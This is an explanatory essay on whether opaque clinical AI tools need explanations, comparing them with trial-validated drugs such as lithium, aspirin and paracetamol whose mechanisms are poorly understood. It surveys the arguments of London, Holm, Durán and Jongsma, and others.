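# Do Opaque Clinical AI Tools Need Explanations if Medicine Already Relies on Treatments It Cannot Explain?

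## What is an opaque decision support tool, and what would it mean to explain one?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment suggestion for a particular patient. Many newer tools are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that the model is so complex that even its designers cannot follow why a given input produced a given output. Philosophers, physicians and regulators disagree about whether good test results are enough for a clinician to rely on such a tool, or whether an explanation is also needed. Part of the dispute concerns existing medical practice, since doctors already prescribe some drugs that trials have shown to work although nobody fully knows how.

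A hospital trial in Taiwan tested a tool that used a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to score the patient's risk of death. If the score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population, the system sent a message to the attending physician's phone. According to *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*, on the health news site The Educated Patient, the message stated that an ECG had come in for patient X and indicated a high risk of mortality, followed by "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions." It did not identify any feature of the tracing, suspected disease or treatment.

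The alerts seem to have reduced deaths. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, report on 15,965 patients and 39 physicians. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group died, against 4.3% in the comparison group, or about seven fewer deaths per thousand patients. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with a cut in the death rate of anywhere from 1% to 30%. Patients with high-risk tracings received more intensive care when the alert was in use, but Lin and colleagues write that exactly how it lowered mortality has yet to be established. A physician who gets this alert today therefore has decent evidence that heeding it saves lives, but doesn't know what in the tracing triggered it.

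### How a tool becomes opaque

Older decision support is easier to follow. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) distinguishes conventional systems, which match a patient's characteristics to an existing knowledge base, from AI-based ones, which apply a model trained on data from other patients. For example, a conventional program might flag a penicillin prescription for someone with a recorded penicillin allergy, using a rule that a person wrote and anyone can look up.

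Nobody writes the rules of a deep learning model. Developers start with a network, which consists of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a transformed version of the sum. The developers then feed in labelled cases, meaning inputs for which they already know the right answer. For a tool like the Taiwanese one, a labelled case is an ECG together with a record of whether and when the patient died. The network turns the tracing into a risk estimate, and a training program measures how far the estimate missed. It then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight went up a little, and adjusts accordingly:

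new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The program repeats this for every case in a large collection, usually many times. The developers of Clairity Breast, a tool that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from an ordinary mammogram, trained it on 421,499 mammograms from 27 facilities, according to *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The label was whether the woman developed cancer within five years. Constance Lehman, a Harvard radiologist who worked on a study of the tool, says it detects changes in the tissue "that the human eye can't see". If Lehman is right, a radiologist cannot check the score by looking more closely at the image.

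The designers of such a model chose the number of layers, the way the layers connect, the data and the measure of error. They can also print out every weight, but the result is a very long list of numbers, none of which means anything by itself, because the output depends on all of them together. Secrecy is a separate matter. Lin and colleagues have published their model's training code but withhold its weights as proprietary. A physician who also had the weights would be no closer to knowing why the phone buzzed for patient X.

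In *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) use "transparency" to mean access to a system's attributes, namely its architecture, training data and procedures, and performance figures. This does not include access to the trained model's inner processes, so a tool can be fully transparent in their sense and still be a black box. People who build these models also notice the lack of explainability. Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*, introduce their own ECG model by complaining that existing predictions lack it.

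### Three things a doctor might be asking for

A doctor who wants a recommendation explained could be asking about the treatment, this particular output, or the tool as a whole. A hypothetical case in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* (Prince and Savulescu, 2025) helps distinguish these questions. In it, an opaque tool estimates that a middle-aged woman has a 70% chance of a heart attack within three months and advises her to start beta blockers immediately.

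How the treatment works in the body is a question about its mechanism, the chain of causes that produces its effect. Beta blockers reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart, which then beats more slowly and needs less oxygen. The woman's doctor learned this in medical school, and it would be true however the tool had picked her.

Someone who asks why the tool recommended the drug for her is asking about the output. Answering would mean identifying what in her data raised the figure to 70%, and perhaps what would have lowered it to 20%.

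Whether to trust the tool at all depends on its record. Do about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% risk of a heart attack go on to have one? Do patients do better when their doctors follow its advice?

As the case stands, the doctor may know how the drug works and nothing else. Suppose instead that the tool is a ten-line checklist that awards points for symptoms, that nobody has ever tested it, and that it recommends a drug that works in some unknown way. The doctor can see exactly how the woman got her score, but has no reason to think the score predicts anything and can't explain how the drug works. Now suppose the tool is a black box again and the drug's mechanism is still unknown, but in a large trial, patients who followed the tool's advice had fewer heart attacks. The doctor then has good reason to trust the tool, but can't explain how it produced the score or how the drug works.

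In Prince and Savulescu's example, the patient has recently complained of neck and jaw pain, discomfort in the upper abdomen, ankle swelling and wheezing, and the doctor also cites these symptoms in recommending the drug. Prince and Savulescu think this makes the decision justifiable, and they may be right. But the symptoms are the doctor's reasons for agreeing with the tool, and the tool may have arrived at its figure another way. That could matter because wheezing can be a sign of heart failure or of asthma, and beta blockers can tighten an asthmatic's airways. A doctor who knew how the tool had treated the wheezing would know whether to worry about this risk.

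The explanation needed also depends on who is asking. In Prince and Savulescu's account, a patient choosing a treatment may want success rates and side effects, the doctor may want to know which symptoms point to the diagnosis, and an approval body wants risks and benefits across a population. Real tools often provide only one of these kinds of information. In an American trial of software that screens ECGs for a weakly pumping heart, doctors received an email about each positive result suggesting that they consider an ultrasound scan. The accompanying report contained a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. Such a description gives information about the tool but does not explain why a particular patient's ECG came out positive.

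### Simple models and after-the-fact accounts

There are two broad ways to answer the question about the output. One is to use an interpretable model from the start, which means a model simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Examples include the checklist above and a decision tree, which sends each patient down a series of yes-or-no branches to a result. These models need no further explanation because every step is visible.

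The other approach is to keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post hoc explanation. For images, this is often a heat map that colours each region by its importance to the result, such as red for important and blue for unimportant. For records and test results, it may be a list of factors, each with a weight.

Lin and colleagues did something similar for their whole trial population. They trained three more models to predict the ECG tool's score, one from patient characteristics, one from standard ECG features, and one from both. They also compared the score with traditional risk measures one at a time, and found that age, heart rate and a standard early warning score tracked it most closely. This is somewhat reassuring, since a physician would expect these measures to be associated with a higher risk of death. However, these analyses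 only describe what high-scoring patients tend to have in common. They do not establish that the network computes anything resembling heart rate, or explain why the tool issued an alert about patient X.

### The Validation View and the Explanation View

The positions in this dispute draw on two ideas from medical research. The first is the randomised trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance. The groups should therefore be alike in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment.

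Evidence-based medicine means basing care on the best available research, combined with clinical expertise and the patient's values. It usually ranks trials above reasoning from mechanism, so a plausible explanation of how a drug should work counts for less than a finding that patients who took it did better.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) states the two sides most clearly. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque tool's output once the tool has met the standards that medicine applies to the safety and reliability of its drugs and devices. The Explanation View also requires a post hoc explanation that enables the clinician to understand why the tool produced that output.

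The Validation View holds that validation is enough to justify relying on a tool, while the Explanation View holds that an explanation is necessary. They therefore disagree only about tools that have passed their tests but come with no explanation, like the ECG alert. Neither view allows a clinician to rely on an untested tool because it comes with a heat map. Neither requires knowing how the treatment works, although the comparison with drugs is about mechanism. Alex John London, who brought that comparison into the debate in 2019, argues that because medicine tolerates unexplained treatments, it should also tolerate unexplained outputs.

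Prince and Savulescu reject both views. They hold that a tool must be accurate and reliable but that its output does not need to be explained. Justifying its use, they add, will probably also require some further reason from the nature and context of the decision. Holm defends the Explanation View but limits it, mainly to decisions that clinician and patient make together, and allows that validation alone may sometimes be enough.

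"Validation" means testing how well a tool performs its stated task, which can range from checking accuracy on new data to running trials that measure what happens to patients. The phrase "drugs and devices" obscures this difference. The ECG alert went through a randomised trial with death as the outcome. The mammogram tool entered the US market as a device, through an order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025). The order's conditions call for tests on independent and representative data, a check that predicted risks match observed ones, results for subgroups, a technical description of the model, warnings on the label, and monitoring after release. They do not mention randomised trials or require a reason for any individual woman's score. Anyone who holds the Validation View still has to say how much testing is enough.

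In US law, explanation helps determine whether decision support software is regulated as a medical device. Some software is exempt, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists among the criteria that the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software that cannot offer this counts as a device. The order for the mammogram tool suggests that the agency then looks mainly at testing, and a device can get through review without explanation.

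Researchers disagree about what the EU's AI Act requires. Freyer and colleagues read it as requiring medical tools to be interpretable or to come with post hoc explanations. Prince and Savulescu read it as requiring sufficient transparency, which they distinguish from explainability, and as giving affected people a right to learn what role the system played in a decision.

### How divided the literature is

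The best count of opinion is a systematic review by Freyer and colleagues. In April 2024 they searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers in English that took a position on whether healthcare decision support must be explainable to be ethically acceptable. Of the 1,662 documents they found, 44 met the criteria. Seventeen argue that explainability is required and 27 argue that it is not.

Those totals make the opponents look more united than they are. All 27 reject a general requirement for explanations, but ten of them think the need for one depends on how serious the decision is, how far the tool automates it, and what care the patient would get otherwise. The other 17 reject the requirement outright, and there are also 17 supporters. The supporters are split as well. Fourteen would accept post hoc explanations, while three insist on interpretable models because they share the opponents'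 low opinion of post hoc methods. Many of the opponents do want clinicians to have statistical validation and openness about a tool's risks and benefits. That information helps clinicians judge whether the tool deserves trust, but it doesn't explain individual outputs.

The review acknowledges some limits. One person did the screening, which earlier research suggests can miss up to 13% of relevant papers. The review also excluded surveys of clinicians and patients, as well as papers that discuss explainability without saying whether it is required. Counting papers also doesn't show how many people hold each view, because several authors appear more than once among the 27, and one philosopher, Durán, has a paper on each side.

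*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes an unresolved controversy between two opposed camps and attributes it partly to a lack of empirical data. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, identify a more basic problem. Researchers still do not agree on what an adequate medical explanation is, including whether it has to identify causes or whether good performance could be enough instead.

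## How does the argument from medical practice run?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the comparison with drugs in a 2019 essay that begins with the opposing view. In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout observed that a doctor who consults an expert may ask whether the expert considered some factor, or how much a finding mattered, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. Swartout wanted programs that give medical advice to meet the same demand, which would require a "domain model" that records what causes what and "domain principles" for acting on it. For a program that advises on doses of the heart drug digoxin, the model might include the fact that low potassium makes the heart more sensitive to the drug, and a principle might be to lower the dose when sensitivity rises. A doctor who asked why the program had lowered a dose could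 then get an answer based on that fact and principle.

London traces this expectation back to Aristotle, who compared people who have practical experience with people who have only theory. The experienced practitioner, or "empiric", knows that chicken keeps people healthy but not why. The theorist knows that lean meat is healthy but doesn't know to prescribe chicken. Someone who has mastered medicine knows that chicken is healthy because it is lean. Aristotle thought it best to have both kinds of knowledge, but if a person can have only one, he preferred the empiric's because it is more useful for acting successfully.

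The modern counterpart of the complete art is structural engineering. An engineer designing a bridge knows which features of the site and materials matter, can quantify them, and can simulate how the bridge will behave under load. The engineer can therefore tell a town council why a pier has to stand where it does and which other parts of the design are negotiable. Such explanations help outsiders hold experts to account and see that a decision isn't arbitrary. London accepts this account of engineering but denies that medicine works the same way.

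### What doctors don't know

Engineers can explain a bridge because they know nearly all the causes that matter, but doctors often don't know how a disease develops or how a treatment acts on it, as with lithium today and with aspirin for most of a century. London also points to drug development. Researchers presumably had a theory of why each drug should work, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials that usually come last, fail there.

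A failed trial may not even show whether the theory was wrong. When London wrote, companies had spent a decade failing to treat Alzheimer's disease by attacking amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. London noted that the theory might be false, or the drugs might not have disrupted amyloid well enough. Two later drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials, so the theory may have been partly right.

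London concludes that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. A doctor who prescribes lithium makes an atheoretic decision, one made without a theory of how the drug works. Doctors make associationist and opaque judgements when a patient differs from the people in the trials. For example, if a trial enrolled mostly men in their fifties and the patient is a woman of eighty with kidney disease, her doctor adjusts the treatment by associating her age and illness with how similar patients have done. The doctor may be unable to say exactly what prompted the adjustment, and an equally qualified colleague might make a different one. London describes this as a model running in "the neural network in the clinician's head".

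Lithium is the stronger of the two examples because trials have shown that it works, whereas probably nobody has tested the doctor's adjustment for the woman of eighty. Her case therefore shows that medicine tolerates opaque judgement, but not that it should. London thinks software has an advantage over doctors because people can readily measure its accuracy and improve it.

### The argument in steps

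London doesn't number the premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An expert's explanation is a good reason to trust the advice when it rests on well-established knowledge of causes.
2. Medicine often lacks such knowledge, and its theories are often wrong.
3. Where knowledge of causes is this poor, careful testing is a better guide to what works than theory is.
4. Doctors already rely on tested treatments, and on their own judgement, without being able to explain either fully.
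5. Machine learning models pick up associations, which may not match causes, so an account of how a model reached its output would not supply the missing knowledge.
6. Choosing a less accurate model because people can follow it exposes patients to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

Therefore, a general rule that medical AI must be explainable or interpretable is unjustified. Doctors should judge a tool by its tested accuracy at the task they want it for.

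London illustrates the claim about associations with a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital and links a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of return. Knowing about this association doesn't tell a doctor what the negative test indicates about the patient, or how to keep the patient out of hospital. The knowledge could even do harm if someone mistook the association for a cause and acted on it. London thinks interpretable models make this mistake more likely, because people can see the associations and find them plausible.

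London also doubts that any meaning of "interpretable" favours simple models. If it means that someone can offer a plausible rationale afterwards, deep learning models often qualify, and so do people. If it means a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, deep learning models fail, but so do large rule-based systems and most human decisions.

London's harshest charge builds on the claim about accuracy. Unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy, London writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Suppose, for illustration, that an opaque model catches 92 of every 100 cancers and an interpretable one catches 88. A hospital that chose the interpretable model would miss four more cancers in every hundred and would need a good reason for its choice.

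In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard treat this as separate from the parallel with drugs. They think the parallel is a powerful argument against giving up opaque tools entirely, but that interpretable tools might still be better. The charge of lethal prejudice also depends on interpretable models being less accurate. Many researchers assume that they are, though the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that they have to be. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, preferring it does not make patients worse off.

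Even where the opaque model is more accurate, the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with the output. Suppose doctors distrust some of the opaque model's correct warnings and act on 90% of them, but act on 97% of the interpretable model's. The opaque model then leads to treatment for about 83 of the 100 patients with cancer, and the interpretable one for about 85. Hatherley and colleagues argue that in such cases a preference for the more accurate black box could itself be a lethal prejudice. Trials of the kind London asks for would help to show whether doctors behave this way with real tools.

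### The conditions London attaches

London doesn't suggest that a hospital should buy a black box because it scored well on old data. The essay sets these conditions:

- Regulators should limit each tool to specific tasks at which testing has shown it to be accurate and reliable, much as a drug's label names the conditions it treats. They should discourage other likely uses.
- Developers should test the tool on several datasets that reflect the diversity of real settings, and should look for the limits beyond which its accuracy breaks down.
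- Before the tool enters practice, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and should measure clinically meaningful outcomes.
- Whoever deploys the tool should plan for continuing audits and reassess its accuracy as clinical conditions change.

London's conditions are demanding. The ECG alert has been tested against standard care in a trial, but the FDA's conditions for the mammogram tool don't include such a trial, so the FDA may allow a device that London would not. London relies on the limit to validated tasks even when discussing a well-known model that gave misleading predictions about pneumonia, and concludes that people should use such models only for questions that can be answered from their data.

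### How much follows

A reader could take this argument to support any of three conclusions. The weakest is that there should be no blanket requirement to explain, though explanations could still be demanded for particular decisions, such as whether to operate. A stronger conclusion is the Validation View, that adequate testing is enough to justify a clinician in using an output. The strongest is that explanations add nothing once a tool has passed its tests.

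London argues for the modest conclusion, calling a blanket requirement "unfounded and potentially harmful" and making a closing recommendation for domains where knowledge of causes is lacking. London also comes close to the Validation View, holding that people can responsibly use validated tools for their tasks "even if the grounds for their superior performance remain opaque". Holm cites London in setting out the case for that view. But London doesn't show that testing is enough for every kind of medical decision. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) objects that London leaves clinicians with little to do except defer to the tool, which threatens shared decision-making.

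London's essay questions whether the benefits of explanations outweigh their drawbacks, without claiming that explanations add nothing. London finds the value of interpretability unclear where a model's associations don't correspond to causes, and doubts that being able to step through a model would improve reliability enough to make up for lost accuracy.

Medical practice best supports a modest conclusion. If doctors are right to prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, then medicine can't have a general rule that they must be able to explain whatever they rely on. A good trial still doesn't settle every question about a treatment, since a doctor has to decide whether lithium suits a particular patient. Explanations can also be useful, because someone who knew how lithium works might be able to design a safer drug.

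McCoy and colleagues (2022) defend a similar position, with more emphasis on evidence-based medicine. They compare an explanation of a model's output to reasoning from mechanism, which evidence-based medicine usually ranks below trials. They value explainability only as a means to goals such as performance and trust, so they warn against pursuing it uncompromisingly and call for better methods of testing. Their position still allows for explanations that demonstrably improve a tool's performance.

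### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On most versions, the believer doesn't have to know how the process works. People trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing any optics.

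Their example is "dose-AI", an imagined black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in trusting a dose, they argue, because a reliable algorithm produced it. They take a formal statement of this idea from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations. In simplified notation it says:

P(next results are trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy | unreliable process that was lucky the first time)

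Staff can't look inside dose-AI to see whether it is reliable, so they need outside evidence. Durán and Jongsma list four indicators. Verification and validation compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data. Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification. The third indicator is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and the fourth is experts' judgement of the system. Evidence that a system is reliable at one hospital may not hold at another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

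Grote calls London an outcome reliabilist and places Durán and Jongsma closer to process reliabilism. London looks mainly at whether patients do better in trials, while Durán and Jongsma also consider how people built, checked and used the system. Grote finds their formal statement too weak. If the lucky process has a 55% chance of getting the next dose right and dose-AI has a 60% chance, the inequality holds, but nobody should give chemotherapy on that basis. Grote adds that Durán and Jongsma haven't worked out the four indicators for medical AI, or said how accurate and robust a tool has to be.

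Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on post hoc explanations. Suppose a second program produces a heat map to explain the first. The doctor needs a reason to believe that the heat map represents what the first program did, and the second program may be just as opaque. A third program that explained the second would have the same problem. This is a good objection to trusting an explanation merely because it looks convincing. It is weaker if researchers can test the explanation method, since reliabilists would presumably accept a well-tested explainer for the same reasons they accept a well-tested model.

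Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is unclear. They say their account doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, although not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. They distinguish more clearly between trusting a result and being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can trust the algorithm completely and still disagree about treatment. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to deliberate about what to do, with the patient where possible, and think this doesn't require an explanation of the algorithm.

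### Is it a double standard?

London's remark about the clinician's head is part of a wider debate about whether people demand more transparency from machines than from each other. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people do this because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (summarised by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society). That may explain the attitude, but it doesn't settle whether machines should meet a higher standard.

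Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that in general AI shouldn't have to meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. People can give reasons for a decision, but the reasons often don't match the process that produced it. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly switched the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Zerilli and colleagues add that judges may settle on an outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. They criticise a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life without "a full and satisfactory explanation".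 They think the stakes of a decision should set the standard of transparency, whether a person or a machine makes it.

They still support a right to explanation, but ask only that explanations take the form people use with each other. Their model is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires and ignores the underlying mechanism. For example, we can explain why Mary stayed in on Saturday by saying that she wants to buy a home and had overspent that week, without describing her neurons. The equivalent for software might be a list of the factors that counted for and against a decision, or a statement of what would have changed it.

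This makes their argument hard to use in support of the Validation View. A cardiologist who told a colleague that a patient was at high risk of death but refused to say why would not meet the ordinary standard among doctors. The ECG alert similarly warns of high risk without giving reasons. Equal treatment seems to require that the alert come with reasons, even imperfect ones. Zerilli and colleagues also allow that a higher standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

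One objection to the comparison comes from Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), who argue that people sometimes need to know how a system is built. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and an automatic system that relied heavily on that one sensor pushed the nose down. An explanation that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply wouldn't help anyone prevent the next crash. People can inspect and change the design of software far more easily than they can rewire a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold people more responsible for how software is designed. This is a strong case for giving investigators and manufacturers access to a system's design, but it gives less support to the Explanation View, which concerns what a clinician needs before relying on an output.

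Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that ordinary reasons are always available. An image classifier may depend on one pixel's value raised to the seventh power, divided by the cube of another's, and so on. No everyday belief corresponds to such a quantity, and a simpler explanation may misstate what the network computed.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts much of the psychological evidence but thinks it overlooks that people often try to live up to the reasons they give. A doctor who says "I'm withholding beta blockers because this patient has asthma" has made a kind of commitment, and colleagues can expect similar caution with the next asthmatic patient. The statement may become a good guide to the doctor's conduct even if it began as a rationalisation. A list of factors generated by a separate program has no such effect on the model it describes. Peters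 claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and allows that AI might still be more accurate or trustworthy overall.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, assumes for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they are opaque in fairly uniform ways, and people have long experience of how one another's judgement goes wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so their hidden processes may go wrong in unfamiliar ways. Hill's main examples are human extinction and new forms of discrimination, but the point also applies in clinics. A senior radiologist has some idea of what a tired junior colleague is likely to miss, but may have no idea what a new model will miss. Testing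 the model on varied patients, as London recommends, is one way to find out, and examining how it reaches its outputs may be another.

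## How can a treatment be justified when nobody knows how it works?

Doctors can find out whether a drug prevents relapses without knowing how it works. They can compare relapse rates in people who take the drug and people who don't, as long as the two groups would have relapsed at similar rates without it. Randomised trials are designed to meet that condition.

### What a trial measures

Suppose each patient has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it. The effect on that patient is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe it, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Researchers can still estimate the average of these differences by comparing the groups, or "arms", of a trial:

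average effect = mean outcome in the treatment arm − mean outcome in the comparison arm

For a yes-or-no outcome, yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so the mean is a proportion. The BALANCE trial compared lithium with valproate, an epilepsy drug, in people with bipolar disorder. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025) reports that 41% of the patients on lithium stayed free of episodes, against 31% on valproate. The average effect of choosing lithium over valproate was 0.41 − 0.31 = 0.10, or ten more people per hundred who stayed free of episodes.

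The same subtraction done with hospital records might mislead. Doctors may prefer lithium for patients who they think will take their tablets and turn up for blood tests, and such patients might do better on any drug. In a randomised trial, the arms can differ in such ways only by chance. One arm can still end up with sicker people, especially in a small trial, but statisticians can calculate how big a difference chance alone is likely to produce, which they can't do for a doctor's preferences.

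Randomisation makes the groups comparable only at the start. The comparison can still become biased if many patients drop out, or if patients know which drug they are taking and this affects what they report. Researchers therefore try to follow everyone and, where they can, keep patients and staff from knowing who is getting which treatment.

Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, interpret this in terms of reliabilism, the theory of knowledge that Durán and Jongsma apply to algorithms. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that doctors can be confident in a drug because it was tested by a reliable method. They also point out that trials have turned out to work despite ignorance about mechanisms, and that this ignorance isn't what makes trials the right test.

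A trial leaves many questions unanswered, including who benefits. The ten-point gain in BALANCE could mean that ten patients in every hundred did better on lithium than they would have on valproate, and the rest would have done equally well on either. It could also mean that thirty did better on lithium and twenty did worse. The trial's two percentages would be the same in both cases. Belmaker notes that BALANCE found no clinical features that predicted who would respond.

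Searching a trial's results for groups who did especially well can mislead. In ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, 9.4% of patients on aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, against 11.8% on placebo. As a warning about such searches, the investigators also divided the patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared to be slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra.

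The average may also change from one population to another. Suppose a drug keeps an extra 12 in 100 people well if they are under sixty, but only an extra 2 in 100 if they are older. The average gain would be 10 in 100 in a trial where 80% of the patients were under sixty (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2), but only 4 in 100 in a clinic where 80% were older. A trial also provides little evidence about doses it didn't use, or about what happens after ten years if it lasted two.

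### Aspirin, paracetamol and lithium

People used relatives of aspirin long before anyone ran trials. In 1763 the English clergyman Edward Stone reported that powdered willow bark had relieved fevers in about fifty people. He tried it partly because it was bitter, like the bark doctors already used against fevers, and partly because willows grow in damp places, where such fevers were common. In the 1870s doctors gave salicin, a compound from the bark, for acute rheumatism, and Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Nobody knew how aspirin worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation.

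Researchers then worked out that aspirin permanently disables the enzyme responsible. Platelets, the blood cells that start clots, can't replace the enzyme, so a small daily dose hinders clotting, though pain relief takes a larger one. Aspirin is now among the better understood drugs. But knowing its mechanism did not settle whether people with heart attacks should take it, because a drug that hinders clotting also causes bleeding. It took trials such as ISIS-2 to show that the benefit outweighed that risk.

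Researchers still can't fully explain how paracetamol relieves pain. Chemists first made it in the 1870s, but few doctors used it until after 1948, when Bernard Brodie and Julius Axelrod found that the body turns an older painkiller, acetanilide, into paracetamol. Acetanilide reduced the blood's ability to carry oxygen, and paracetamol seemed to give the same relief without that harm. Researchers have since proposed that paracetamol weakly blocks the enzyme that aspirin disables, that the brain converts it into another active substance, and that it acts through nerve pathways that use serotonin. They haven't agreed on how much each mechanism contributes.

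Doctors can explain how paracetamol does its worst harm, and how the antidote works, far better than they can explain why the drug helps a headache. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a toxic substance and neutralises it with glutathione. An overdose uses up the glutathione, and the toxic substance then destroys liver cells. The antidote, acetylcysteine, helps the liver make more glutathione. Doctors decide whether to give it by comparing the level of paracetamol in the patient's blood with the number of hours since the overdose.

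Lithium entered modern psychiatry through a theory that was probably wrong. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, describe how the psychiatrist John Cade noticed that urine from manic patients was particularly toxic to guinea pigs. Cade blamed uric acid compounds, gave the animals lithium urate and found that it calmed them. Lithium carbonate also calmed them, so Cade tried it on patients and in 1949 reported spectacular results in about a dozen of them.

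Belmaker calls the theory "completely false" and also doubts the animal work, because injecting lithium into the abdomen causes painful ulcers and an animal in pain moves less. Sakrajda and Rybakowski are less dismissive about uric acid. They cite a 2016 meta-analysis that found higher levels in people with bipolar disorder, but say its role needs more study.

Cade soon stopped using lithium and forbade it at the hospital. Meanwhile cardiologists were recommending lithium chloride, which tastes salty, to heart patients who had to avoid ordinary salt, causing a wave of deaths from lithium poisoning. According to Belmaker, lithium came back into use because of flame spectrometry, a new laboratory technique that made it easy to measure lithium in the blood. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou found by experiment, first in dogs, that lithium was safe if its level stayed within a certain range.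 He did not need a theory of mania to find that range.

Researchers found it harder to establish whether lithium prevented new episodes. Schou used a "mirror method", which compares each patient's illness before and during treatment. The psychiatrist Barry Blackwell attacked this work as unconvincing, and such criticism delayed the drug's use in Britain and America. One weakness of the method is that people tend to start treatment after a bad spell, and bad spells often pass regardless of treatment.

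Later trials compared lithium with placebo and with other drugs, and not all favoured it. In a twelve-month study led by Charles Bowden, lithium did no better than placebo on most measures, although Belmaker says a later meta-analysis did not confirm this. Sakrajda and Rybakowski describe lithium as the first choice for preventing recurrences in all major guidelines, but Belmaker thinks it is only one of several good options.

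There are too many candidates for lithium's mechanism. Lithium blocks an enzyme that cells need to recycle inositol, which they use to relay signals, so it may reduce excessive signalling. It also inhibits another enzyme, GSK-3β, which acts on more than a hundred other molecules. Sakrajda and Rybakowski think much of the evidence points to these two effects, but they can't say which of GSK-3β's many targets matters most. They also report that a genetic study of some 40,000 people with bipolar disorder found no common variants of the GSK-3β gene that raised the risk. Belmaker adds that several epilepsy drugs and antipsychotics also work in bipolar disorder, and nobody has found a mechanism they share with lithium.

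Doctors nevertheless know how the body handles lithium and what harm it can do. The body doesn't break it down, and the kidneys excrete it in much the same way as sodium. Dehydration or a sudden cut in salt intake can therefore raise the level in the blood, as can some diuretics, blood pressure drugs and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Doctors commonly aim for a blood level of 0.6 to 0.8 millimoles per litre and watch for poisoning above about 1.5. They also check the kidneys, thyroid and calcium levels, because years of treatment can harm the kidneys, thyroid and parathyroid glands.

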